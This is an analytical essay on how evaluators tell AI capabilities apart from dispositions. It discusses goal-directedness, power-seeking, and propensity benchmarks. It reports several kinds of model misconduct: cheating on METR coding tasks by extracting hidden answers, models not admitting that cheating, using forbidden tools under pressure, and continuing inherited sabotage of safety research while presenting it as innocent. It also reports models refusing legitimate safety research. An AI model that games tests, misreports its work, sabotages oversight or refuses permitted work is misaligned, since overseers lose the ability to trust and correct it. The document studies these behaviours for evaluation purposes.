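Carrying out a long plan takes more than this. Suppose a system has three weeks to organize a conference. The first venue cancels, a speaker doesn't reply, and nobody has told it whether to look for a sponsor. To succeed, it has to keep trying after setbacks and set intermediate goals its instructions never mentioned. Persistence is a disposition, and choosing intermediate goals requires some way of deciding which means are acceptable. So a test of the longest task a system can finish, which many evaluators now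 use, measures some of its dispositions as well as its planning ability.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed, and a strong model that doesn't bother is not. The measure compares three scores:

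*goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)*

A result of 1 means the model used its full abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

The tasks involved imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it had to measure several times to get a reliable height. Suppose two blocks picked at random would make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17, and its towers actually average 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

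To find the middle figure, Everitt and colleagues had the model do only the measuring and recorded the size of its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that carefully throughout the whole task. Other tasks required the model to think of many arrangements of blocks, or to carry out a plan despite random interference.

Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it had to choose the arrangement first.

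The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a direct test of persistence, in which a tower fell during building and the model could start again or give up. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

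These were early-2025 models in a toy setting, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks, because the researchers use those tasks to estimate its ability. A model that made little effort on any task would therefore appear less capable than it is, but fully goal-directed. Even a model that tries hard may fail the large task because it cannot work out how the parts fit together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly notes that consistent failure may reflect limited ability, so it also examines the model's internal activity for plans and beliefs.

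Everitt and colleagues have shown that a system can be good at something and not use that ability, even with no reason to hide it. Goal-directedness is an odd case for the distinction between capacities and governing dispositions. It counts as a governing disposition because it helps determine whether a system will use its abilities. But it doesn't determine what the system uses them for, so it can serve a bad end, as a burglar's courage does.

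More goal-directedness is not always better, even when the goal is good. Everitt and colleagues give the example of making money, which is good unless it is done by fraud. Similarly, a system asked to fill a conference hall might invent a celebrity speaker if it used every ability it had.

### Whether planners tend to seek resources

Planning may also favour certain intermediate goals, whatever the final goal is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this *instrumental convergence thesis* in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the intermediate goals he had in mind: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources. The argument goes roughly like this:

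1. A few things, such as money, computing power and continued existence, are useful for a very wide range of final goals.
2. A sufficiently good planner will notice this.
3. A planner that is trying to achieve its final goal will therefore tend to pursue these things, even if nobody told it to.

If this is right, two planners with opposite final goals might act in much the same way for a long time. A system whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to corner the market in malaria drugs would both begin by getting money and laboratories, and both would have reason to avoid being switched off. An assessor who saw only that stage couldn't tell them apart.

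*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a mathematical proof about power, which it defines as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the proof, the best way to pursue a randomly chosen goal tends, in many kinds of environment, to lead to states with more power. For instance, if one door leads to a single room and another to a corridor with ten rooms, most randomly chosen destinations are down the corridor.

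The result concerns ideal planners with randomly chosen goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. The scope of the goal also matters. A robot whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee has a reason to keep operating only until the coffee arrives, so it has little use for large sums of money.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the usefulness of resources doesn't establish how much power a planner will seek. Most people want some money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The paper argues that this is partly because most of us don't find world domination appealing, not only because we expect to fail. Concluding that a system will take control from us requires a further claim about how far it will go and at whose expense.

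This objection seems right, and it shows where disposition matters. More money would help the conference organizer, and it might reasonably ask for a larger budget. It could also get the money by breaking into the university's accounts. It can find both options because it can plan, but whether it takes the second depends on what else it cares about and how it weighs the risk.

The thesis still has some content despite the objection. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Assessors therefore have the least reassurance about the most capable systems.

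Training may strengthen the tendency. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximize their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. It adds that punishing such actions may not solve the problem, because acquiring resources often leads to results that trainers reward. If trainers punish only what they notice, the system may learn to acquire resources discreetly.

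### How the three compare

| | Describing it without an end | What it serves most easily | How training can change dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Easy | Depends on the task; exploits favour attackers | Little change from secure code; broad misalignment from unexplained insecure code |
| Persuasion | Possible, but one must say which means are allowed | Whichever side can make more claims, true or false | Selecting the most persuasive replies reduced accuracy; imitation raised it |
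| Planning | Easy for drawing up a plan, harder for carrying out a long one | Resources and survival, if the final goal is broad enough | Rewarding results may also reward persistence and discreet acquisition |

Coding is the closest to neutral of the three, although how neutral it is varies by task, and the training examples matter a good deal. Persuasion comes next, since it can be used to argue either side, but a persuasiveness score doesn't measure whether the system respects its listeners and tells them the truth, which is much of what an evaluator would want to know.

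Strategic planning is the hardest of the three to rank. It can serve at least as wide a range of final goals as coding can. But a system that can complete long tasks unsupervised must already have some persistence and some way of choosing among means, so its planning score partly reflects its dispositions. For systems that carry out their own plans, planning therefore ranks last in how well capability can be assessed apart from disposition. It would rank much closer to coding for a system that only drafts plans and leaves people to approve and execute each step.

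## Measuring a capability when the system may not try

When a system abandons a long project, its score doesn't show whether it planned badly or gave up easily. To tell which, an assessor needs to know what the system would have achieved if it had kept trying, and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how to understand such conditional claims.

### Succeeding if one tries

The *conditional analysis* of ability holds that someone can do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. Some versions replace "tried" with "chose" or "intended". G. E. Moore defended an early version in 1912 to show that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events determine everything they do. On his view, a man who stayed at home could have gone out, provided that he would have done so if he had chosen to.

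The analysis is useful to an assessor because it separates ability from willingness. A pianist who refuses to play at a party can still play, since she would have played if she had tried. But Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents' Abilities* that the analysis gets many cases wrong.

In some of these, something temporarily blocks, or "masks", an ability. A swimmer with a cramp would fail if she tried to swim now, but she hasn't lost the ability to swim. The obvious repair is to add the condition that nothing interferes, but panic, a crowded pool or a weight on her feet could also interfere, and nobody can list everything that might. If "interference" just means whatever makes her fail, then people who never learned to swim would count as able to swim, because they too would succeed if nothing made them fail.

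Masks can also differ from person to person. Jaster imagines two people who each hit the bull's eye in seven cases out of ten but miss in different conditions. Both have the ability, though no single list of good conditions fits them both.

Other cases involve people who cannot bring themselves to try. The usual example is someone with a phobia, but Jaster prefers a thoroughly brainwashed member of a cult. He would succeed if he tried to leave, so the analysis implies that he can leave, which seems wrong. To work out what would happen if he tried, we imagine the situation most like the real one in which he does try. The brainwashing hasn't worked in that situation, so we have left out what actually stops him. Requiring that he also be able to try doesn't help much, because we would then have to explain that ability, and saying that he would try if he tried explains nothing.

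Jaster allows that people like this may have the ability in one sense and lack it in another. A juggler in a coma still has her *general* ability to juggle, which doesn't depend on her temporary circumstances, but she lacks the *specific* ability to juggle tonight. Evaluators of AI systems often want to know about a general ability, but they have to infer it from what a system does in specific situations.

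### What counts as trying for a model

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine-learning models, which may have no intentions. By their exact definition, a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across many examples of the task: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the output succeeds. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings for choosing each word and any filters around the model.

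An explanation of this kind is good if it correctly predicts what the model would have done had things been a little different. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test, on which an output is directed at a task if:

- it changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and
- it stays the same when she changes something that doesn't.

Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model told to answer "57" to everything fails the first condition. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 may say "57", but will probably fail the second, because it is likely to give a different number when the question is reworded. Neither model's correct answer is evidence that it can add. A wrong answer can still be a genuine attempt, because the test depends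 on how the answer changes, not on whether it is right.

Harding and Sharadin build an evaluation procedure on this test. The evaluator gives the model many examples under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that isn't an attempt, and checks how often the remaining outputs succeed. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably in at least one set of conditions. They warn that the result is less trustworthy if the model tries on only a narrow range of examples.

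The test doesn't work for every task. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. An evaluator also has to think of a rival explanation before she can rule it out. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of logical inference. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion because it shared enough words with the premises. Researchers discovered this only by writing examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. When behavioural tests are inconclusive, Harding and Sharadin suggest examining what happens inside the model.

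### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin raise an objection to their own account. Suppose safety training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever anyone typed. The model would be in much the same position as the cult member. The definition may imply that it still has the ability, because it would succeed if it tried, even though we would naturally say that the training had removed the ability.

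They reply that they aren't sure "if it tried" is definitely true or false of such a model, since they use "trying" in such a thin sense. In case it is, they offer an amendment from the philosophical literature, which says that someone can do a thing if some action is *practically available* to her and she would typically do the thing if she tried that action. For a model that only writes text, they suggest an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. The perfect refuser has almost no chance of producing hate speech, so under this amendment it would lack the ability to produce it.

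The amendment gives the natural answer, but it brings a disposition back into the definition, because how likely a model is to write something is a matter of what it tends to do. If training made an output rare enough, the model would by definition lose the capability, even if it still had everything it needed to produce that output.

An assessor of dangerous capabilities would do better to keep the original definition, because she can then report that the model would probably succeed if it tried, but that nobody has got it to try. Like the juggler in a coma, the model has the general ability but lacks the specific one. Reporting that "the model can't do it" would be misleading if someone might steal a copy and retrain it to try.

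Harding and Sharadin say that if a filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would lack the ability to produce such outputs, but the model itself would still have it. The filter would mask the ability, as a cramp masks a swimmer's ability to swim. They think that ordinary safety training, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers, also leaves most abilities intact and mainly makes the model less likely to try to use them. Such training changes the model relatively little, and modest further training can undo it.

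### Two scores of zero

Success is therefore stronger evidence about a capability than failure. If a system solves a problem without guessing or remembering the answer, it was able to solve it. If it fails, it may have been unable to solve the problem, but it may also have refused or made little effort. The evaluator may also have done poor *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a system's best performance.

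Suppose an evaluator gives two models, D and E, fifty programs that each contain one security flaw. Both score zero, D because it declines every request and E because the suspicious line it names in each program is always the wrong one. E's answers change when the program changes and stay the same when the evaluator rewords the request, so they count as attempts.

If E could find 6% of such flaws under these conditions, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of missing all fifty, so its true success rate is probably below 6%. She can't infer anything about D's ability from its score, because once she discards the refusals, she has no attempts left. D might be able to find every flaw or none.

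Now suppose that D had agreed to examine two programs and found the flaws in both. A model that could find only 22% of the flaws would still find both about one time in twenty. D may also have agreed to those two because they looked harmless, and the flaws in such programs may be easier to find.

The evaluator then obtains a version of D that doesn't refuse, and it finds 41 of the flaws. She gives E a tool for running the programs, and it finds 20. E's earlier score of zero was good evidence about what E could do without the tool, but reporting that E can't find flaws would have been a mistake.

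Weak effort is harder to spot than refusal. A model might read only the first page of each program and guess. Models in the block-building experiments did something similar when they measured each block too few times, as they often did. Some systems may also underperform deliberately, so a low score may be weak evidence that a system lacks the capability unless the evaluator has reason to think it was trying.

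The same confusion occurs in real tests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines whether models give harmful help when they work in different languages. Its main scoring method groups together all answers without harmful help, whether the model refused, misunderstood or wrote something unusable. An automated check of 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi, from four fairly small models, classified only 40.0% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had deflected the request because of the language or failed to produce a proper answer. Someone who saw only the main scores might have mistaken many of these failures for caution. In the larger models, refusal was the most common reason for the absence of harmful help in every language, so the same score was better evidence of caution.

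How often a system must succeed before we say that it "can" do something depends on the purpose. Jaster points out that we wouldn't usually say that a darts player who hits the bull's eye once in a hundred throws can hit it, though in some contexts we might. For dangerous capabilities the standard may have to be low, because someone who can try many times without getting caught needs to succeed only once.

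*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, recommends reporting three results separately: a model's knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests, and the harmfulness of its answers. Knowledge alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses to use it. If a model refuses most requests but gives usable help with the few it answers, its resistance alone understates the risk. The framework doesn't add the results together because they are in different units. For D, this would mean reporting the fifty refusals and the 41 flaws separately, because an average would describe neither version of the model.

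### Bringing out what a system can do

Better prompts and tools are usually the easiest remedy. According to Harding and Sharadin, showing a model a few solved examples helps it attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They also argue that giving every model the same prompt isn't necessarily fair, because different conditions hold different models back. Evaluators should therefore look for the conditions in which each model does best, but they must still exclude prompts that give the answer away.

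However hard evaluators look, somebody may later find a better prompt, so the score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If the score is still rising with each week of work, the evaluators probably haven't reached the model's limit. They can be more confident once it levels off, although a new tool could raise it again. Readers need to know how thorough the search was. The framework from Carro and colleagues includes a place for these details, including the model's version, settings, tools and *inference budget*, which limits how much text or how many queries it may use.

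Further training can reveal abilities that prompts do not, but it may also create them. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as strictly a new model, but if it needed very little training to succeed, they take this as indirect evidence that the original could already do the task. They suggest that the amount of training required might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. There is no clear point at which eliciting an ability becomes teaching it, just as there is none between an evening's revision that restores someone's French and three years of classes that teach it to her for the first time. Whether the training elicited the ability or taught it matters less for judging danger if attackers could do the same training.

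Evaluators can also ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse, since they may learn very little without one. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes models that sometimes refused nearly everything to do with harm after researchers had removed some of their internal connections. The models even declined to say whether a request was harmful or to explain why, so it was impossible to tell whether they still had those abilities.

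A version without refusals may differ from the released model in other ways, because changing a model can damage or improve unrelated skills. The same study checked whether its altered models still wrote coherently, which helps to distinguish the loss of a particular ability from general damage. Removing refusals also does not ensure that a model will make an effort or follow the rules of the test. The results do not measure how well the released model's refusals would hold up, which requires a test of what that model tends to do.

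### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, tried to measure the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that often broke the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced the model as the company's new flagship. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with some safeguards removed.

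METR wanted to estimate Sol's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

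Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising one's score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated runs like this:

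| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

To see how the figures can differ so much, suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats successfully five times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, it is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If cheating counts as success, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the task falls within the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as success. When counting cheating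 as success has this effect on many of the longest tasks, the estimated horizon exceeds the longest task in the test, and the evaluator has to extrapolate. An estimate of 270 hours is far beyond what tasks of a day or less can establish.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would never have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on, while counting it as success assumes that Sol always would have. The second assumption isn't needed if the evaluator wants to measure Sol's skill at getting a passing mark by any means.

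Sol's honest ability could still fall outside the range between the lowest and highest figures. METR may have missed some cheating and counted it as success, which would make even 11.3 hours too high. Weak effort or poor prompts may have caused some of the honest failures, which would make 11.3 hours too low.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard the cheating runs if they weren't attempts at the task, but their behavioural test might not identify those runs. A model that copies a hidden answer will change its answer when the task changes and keep it when only the wording changes, just as a model that solves the task would. To tell copying from solving, the evaluator would need a change that affects only one of them, such as removing the hidden answer.

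Discarding the cheating runs is the most principled option in theory, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Discarding is also safe only if the cheating runs are a fair sample of all the runs. If Sol tended to cheat when it was stuck, the remaining runs will include too many of the tasks it found easy.

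The spread shows that METR couldn't measure Sol's skill at these tasks without deciding how to treat its disposition to cheat. That decision also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer reports that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the figure with cheating counted as success is more than twenty times higher. The case also qualifies the rule that success shows ability, because a system that passes a task by cheating hasn't shown that it can solve it.

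The three treatments give almost the same result for a model that hardly ever cheats, so the spread in Sol's results doesn't show that every capability measurement is this uncertain. It also doesn't show that Sol has three different levels of skill or that there is no fact about what Sol could do honestly, and it isn't evidence that Sol can do 270-hour projects.

For some purposes, the cheating runs are good evidence of capability. A model that finds hidden source code has shown some skill at getting around restrictions. Someone assessing its ability to attack computer systems should count that, even if she would disqualify the same run in a test of ordinary programming. She therefore has to decide which capability she is measuring before deciding what counts as success.

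Better tests might narrow the spread. METR believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions, as well as on the model's own tendencies. Clearer rules and fewer faults in the test environment would leave more runs without cheating to count, but the problem would remain if the model found new faults.

METR still judged that Sol's capabilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models in software and research, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is reasonable and doesn't require a precise time horizon. But extrapolating from a trend can miss a sudden jump, and the other scores are only as reliable as OpenAI's own checks for cheating. OpenAI also had to approve METR's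 post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

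## Measuring the disposition itself

METR wanted to keep Sol's cheating from distorting its estimate of Sol's skill, but anyone studying how Sol behaves would want to measure that cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to reach its goal by an out-of-scope or forbidden action. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

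A rate like this is the simplest measure of a propensity, but it depends on the tasks as well as the model. If AISI had added more tasks that nobody could solve honestly, both rates would probably have risen without any change in the models. Capability scores have the same weakness, since they fall when an examiner adds harder questions. Psychologists deal with this by describing the test-taker and the question separately and predicting the result from both. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have tried to do the same for propensities.

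### Too little and too much

For capabilities, the usual method is *item response theory*, in which a common formula is:

*P = σ(a(θ − b))*

P is the probability that the test-taker gets a question right, θ is her ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The slope a, which is always positive, sets how sharply her chances improve as her ability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, someone with ability 0 has a 12% chance, someone with ability 2 has a 50% chance, and someone with ability 4 has an 88% chance. The chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises, because being better at arithmetic doesn't make anyone worse at an arithmetic question.

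A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best for someone who wants the most money on average. A very cautious person takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot. To choose well, one needs a level of risk aversion somewhere between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Their formula, with the symbols slightly simplified, is:

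*P = A × σ(k(θ − L)) × σ(k(U − θ))*

Here θ is the strength of the tendency. The part containing L falls towards zero when the tendency is too weak, and the part containing U does so when it is too strong. The slope k and the multiplier A both depend on r, which is half the distance between the limits:

*k = a + e^(1/r) − 1*

*A = 1 ÷ σ(kr)²*

The multiplier makes success certain at the midpoint, however narrow the band. The adjusted slope makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success close to one half at each limit.

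For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1, on a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk and positive numbers mean avoiding it. If a is 1, then r is 2, k is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08, which gives these results:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.17 |

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the term containing U becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability, so a capability is mathematically the special case in which no amount is too much.

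Caution in a flaw-finding system fits the two-sided curve well, because a system with too little helps attackers and one with too much turns away the maintainers it was built for. Other tendencies, such as a readiness to sabotage the system's developer, are unwelcome in any amount. These can be represented by dropping the lower limit from the formula, so that the curve only falls as the tendency grows.

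### What the two-sided model has predicted

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on twelve language models. For each tendency, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency and not a lack of skill. GPT-4.1 assigned the limits using a written scale. The researchers then looked for the value of θ that made each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

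They also told the models how strongly to show each tendency, on a scale from −3 to +3, and checked whether the measured value followed. It usually did, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, although one model hardly responded when told to be introverted or extraverted. This shows that the measure can detect instructed changes in a tendency, but not that an instructed tendency works like one the model has without being told.

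A harder test was whether tendencies help predict behaviour on other tasks. The researchers used 360 questions, each with a passage of text, and half of the questions couldn't be answered from the passage. A model that tends to answer when it doesn't know should do badly on that half. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would get right, first using only the abilities each question required and then adding what it demanded of the tendency.

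They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Predictions from the abilities alone averaged 0.67 to 0.69, and adding the tendency raised these averages by just under 0.02. On six existing test sets not designed around a tendency, including law-school and civil-service exams, the average gain was 0.019 when the classifier had not been trained on questions from the set being tested. When it had, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

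So knowing about tendencies helps a little. The classifier's inputs also described the questions, not the models, so it had to infer the models' tendencies from their record of successes. The results therefore support the claim that tendencies affect performance more strongly than the claim that a model's measured θ will predict its behavior.

The tendencies were also mild. The researchers measured preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, and an assessor couldn't learn from any of these whether a flaw-finder sells what it finds. In October 2026 Romero and colleagues released questions for 28 tendencies, including the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but they haven't yet used them to measure any system. When a second AI model assigned limits to the 8,374 usable questions without seeing the intended limits, it matched both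 exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. This is fair agreement about what the questions demand, but it doesn't show that a model's choice among three written options predicts what the model would do.

### Asking a model what it would do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think questionnaires are poor evidence of how a model will behave. Most of the questionnaires they criticize briefly describe a situation and ask a model what it would do or which action is right. To infer from the answers that a system is safe, one has to assume that the model will act in line with them when it works as an agent, with tools and a stream of incoming information, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the others it will meet.

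They mainly dispute the assumption about agents. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent in that position might instead receive colleagues' lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a rival's product and a cheerful email that mentions an upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that it had a chance to escape, and then act by running commands instead of answering yes or no.

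Psychologists face the same problem with people, so they check a questionnaire about extraversion, for example, against how sociable its respondents are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that only experiments can settle whether models' answers carry over to their behavior. Their objection applies in part to the two-sided model, because the tests of its predictions used more written questions. It doesn't affect the formula, which could just as well use records of what agents did.

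Models' accounts of their past conduct are not reassuring either. Axios reports that models that had cheated often failed to admit it when AISI questioned them, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### PropensityBench

Researchers can give a model something harmful to do and see whether it does it, instead of asking the model what it would do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026) gave models simulated tools for dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation.

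Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a job, a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions explain that both tools would finish the job, forbid the harmful one, and describe the damage it would do. The researchers designed the harmful tool so that the model only has to call it by name, so that the choice would reflect the model's tendency and not its ability.

Whenever the model uses the safe tool correctly, the tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. After an opening round without pressure, it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. There are six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses, threats to replace the model and hints that nobody is watching. Pairing each kind with each of the 979 scenarios gives 5,874 tasks.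 The score is the share of tasks in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point.

Results for some of the twelve models were:

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
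| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The last column is the most worrying. When the researchers changed only the forbidden tool's name, o4-mini used it almost four times as often, even though the instructions still forbade it and described the harm. The model had apparently been reacting more to alarming words than to the consequences of using the tool.

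When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tools were allowed, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time. This only partly supports the criticism of questionnaires, because the question was about the rules rather than what the model would do. A model that correctly predicted its own misconduct could have given the same answer.

The effect of pressure is harder to interpret than the averages suggest, because a model under pressure also gets more chances to misbehave. It gets one round without pressure and up to twelve more with it. If o3 had kept its 2.2% rate in every round, it could have used the forbidden tool in as many as 25% of tasks by the end, so repetition alone could account for its rise to 10.5%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives at most 39%, about half the observed rate, so pressure or the growing record of failed attempts must have made that model more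 likely to use the forbidden tool. Comparing the urgent messages with twelve neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

A single score for a model also hides differences between domains. Under pressure, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of biology tasks and 31.3% of cybersecurity tasks. Scores barely correlated with general capability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking (about 0.10), so in this group of models, at least, an assessor couldn't have inferred the disposition from the capability.

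### Whether simulated tools show what a capable model would do

Sehwag and colleagues want to learn how a model would behave with dangerous abilities before it has them. Giving it a tool that stands in for those abilities is a sensible way to start. Someone who takes money from an open till has shown something about himself even if he couldn't crack a safe, and a model's choice to use the tool can similarly show something about its disposition.

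But these tasks don't measure how often a model would carry out a real attack on a network. A real attack takes many steps, and the model could stop at any of them, whereas here a single call completes the harm. The tasks may overstate the risk for that reason, and also because the only way to finish the job is to break the rule. They may understate it because real opportunities to do harm seldom come with a label and a warning. A model that finds its own way into a system has to recognise, without being told, that it shouldn't go in.

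A model's dispositions might also change as it acquired the ability. Training on insecure code changed how GPT-4o behaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, and training a model to be an expert attacker might change its behavior in other areas too. PropensityBench is good evidence of how models from 2025 and earlier treated an explicit prohibition when the permitted route was blocked, but weak evidence of how often a more capable successor would misuse skills of its own.

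### Would models sabotage safety research?

AISI has tested whether models will sabotage research meant to make their successors safe. This disposition matters more as developers hand their own research to AI systems, and deliberately bad work might be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company. The tasks included making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some tasks the model to be changed was the assistant itself. A second AI system simulated the user and the computer. It found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm.

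Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Refusing openly is much better than sabotage, but it can still be a fault in a safety researcher, and these refusals are a real example of caution outside the useful range. The evaluator also learns less from a refusal, because a model that declines the job has no opportunity to sabotage it.

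AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round that tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios. Again, none of them started any sabotage, and the two newest almost never refused.

AISI added a test in which the sabotage had already begun. Another model wrote the opening of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and the tested model received this as the history of its own work. It could then correct the damage or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as innocent 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

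These results are less direct, because language models are trained to continue what they are given, and a model that continues a bad plan might never think of it unaided. But a model could inherit a bad plan by taking over another's unfinished work, and then it would matter a great deal whether it corrected the sabotage. AISI doesn't know how closely continuing sabotage is related to starting it.

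### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model completes 297 independent runs without any sabotage. A model that sabotaged 1% of its runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing that many without sabotaging any, so the true rate in such situations is probably below 1%. That would be reassuring for an assistant that does a few dozen jobs a year, but a company that gives it 10,000 jobs could still face up to a hundred acts of sabotage.

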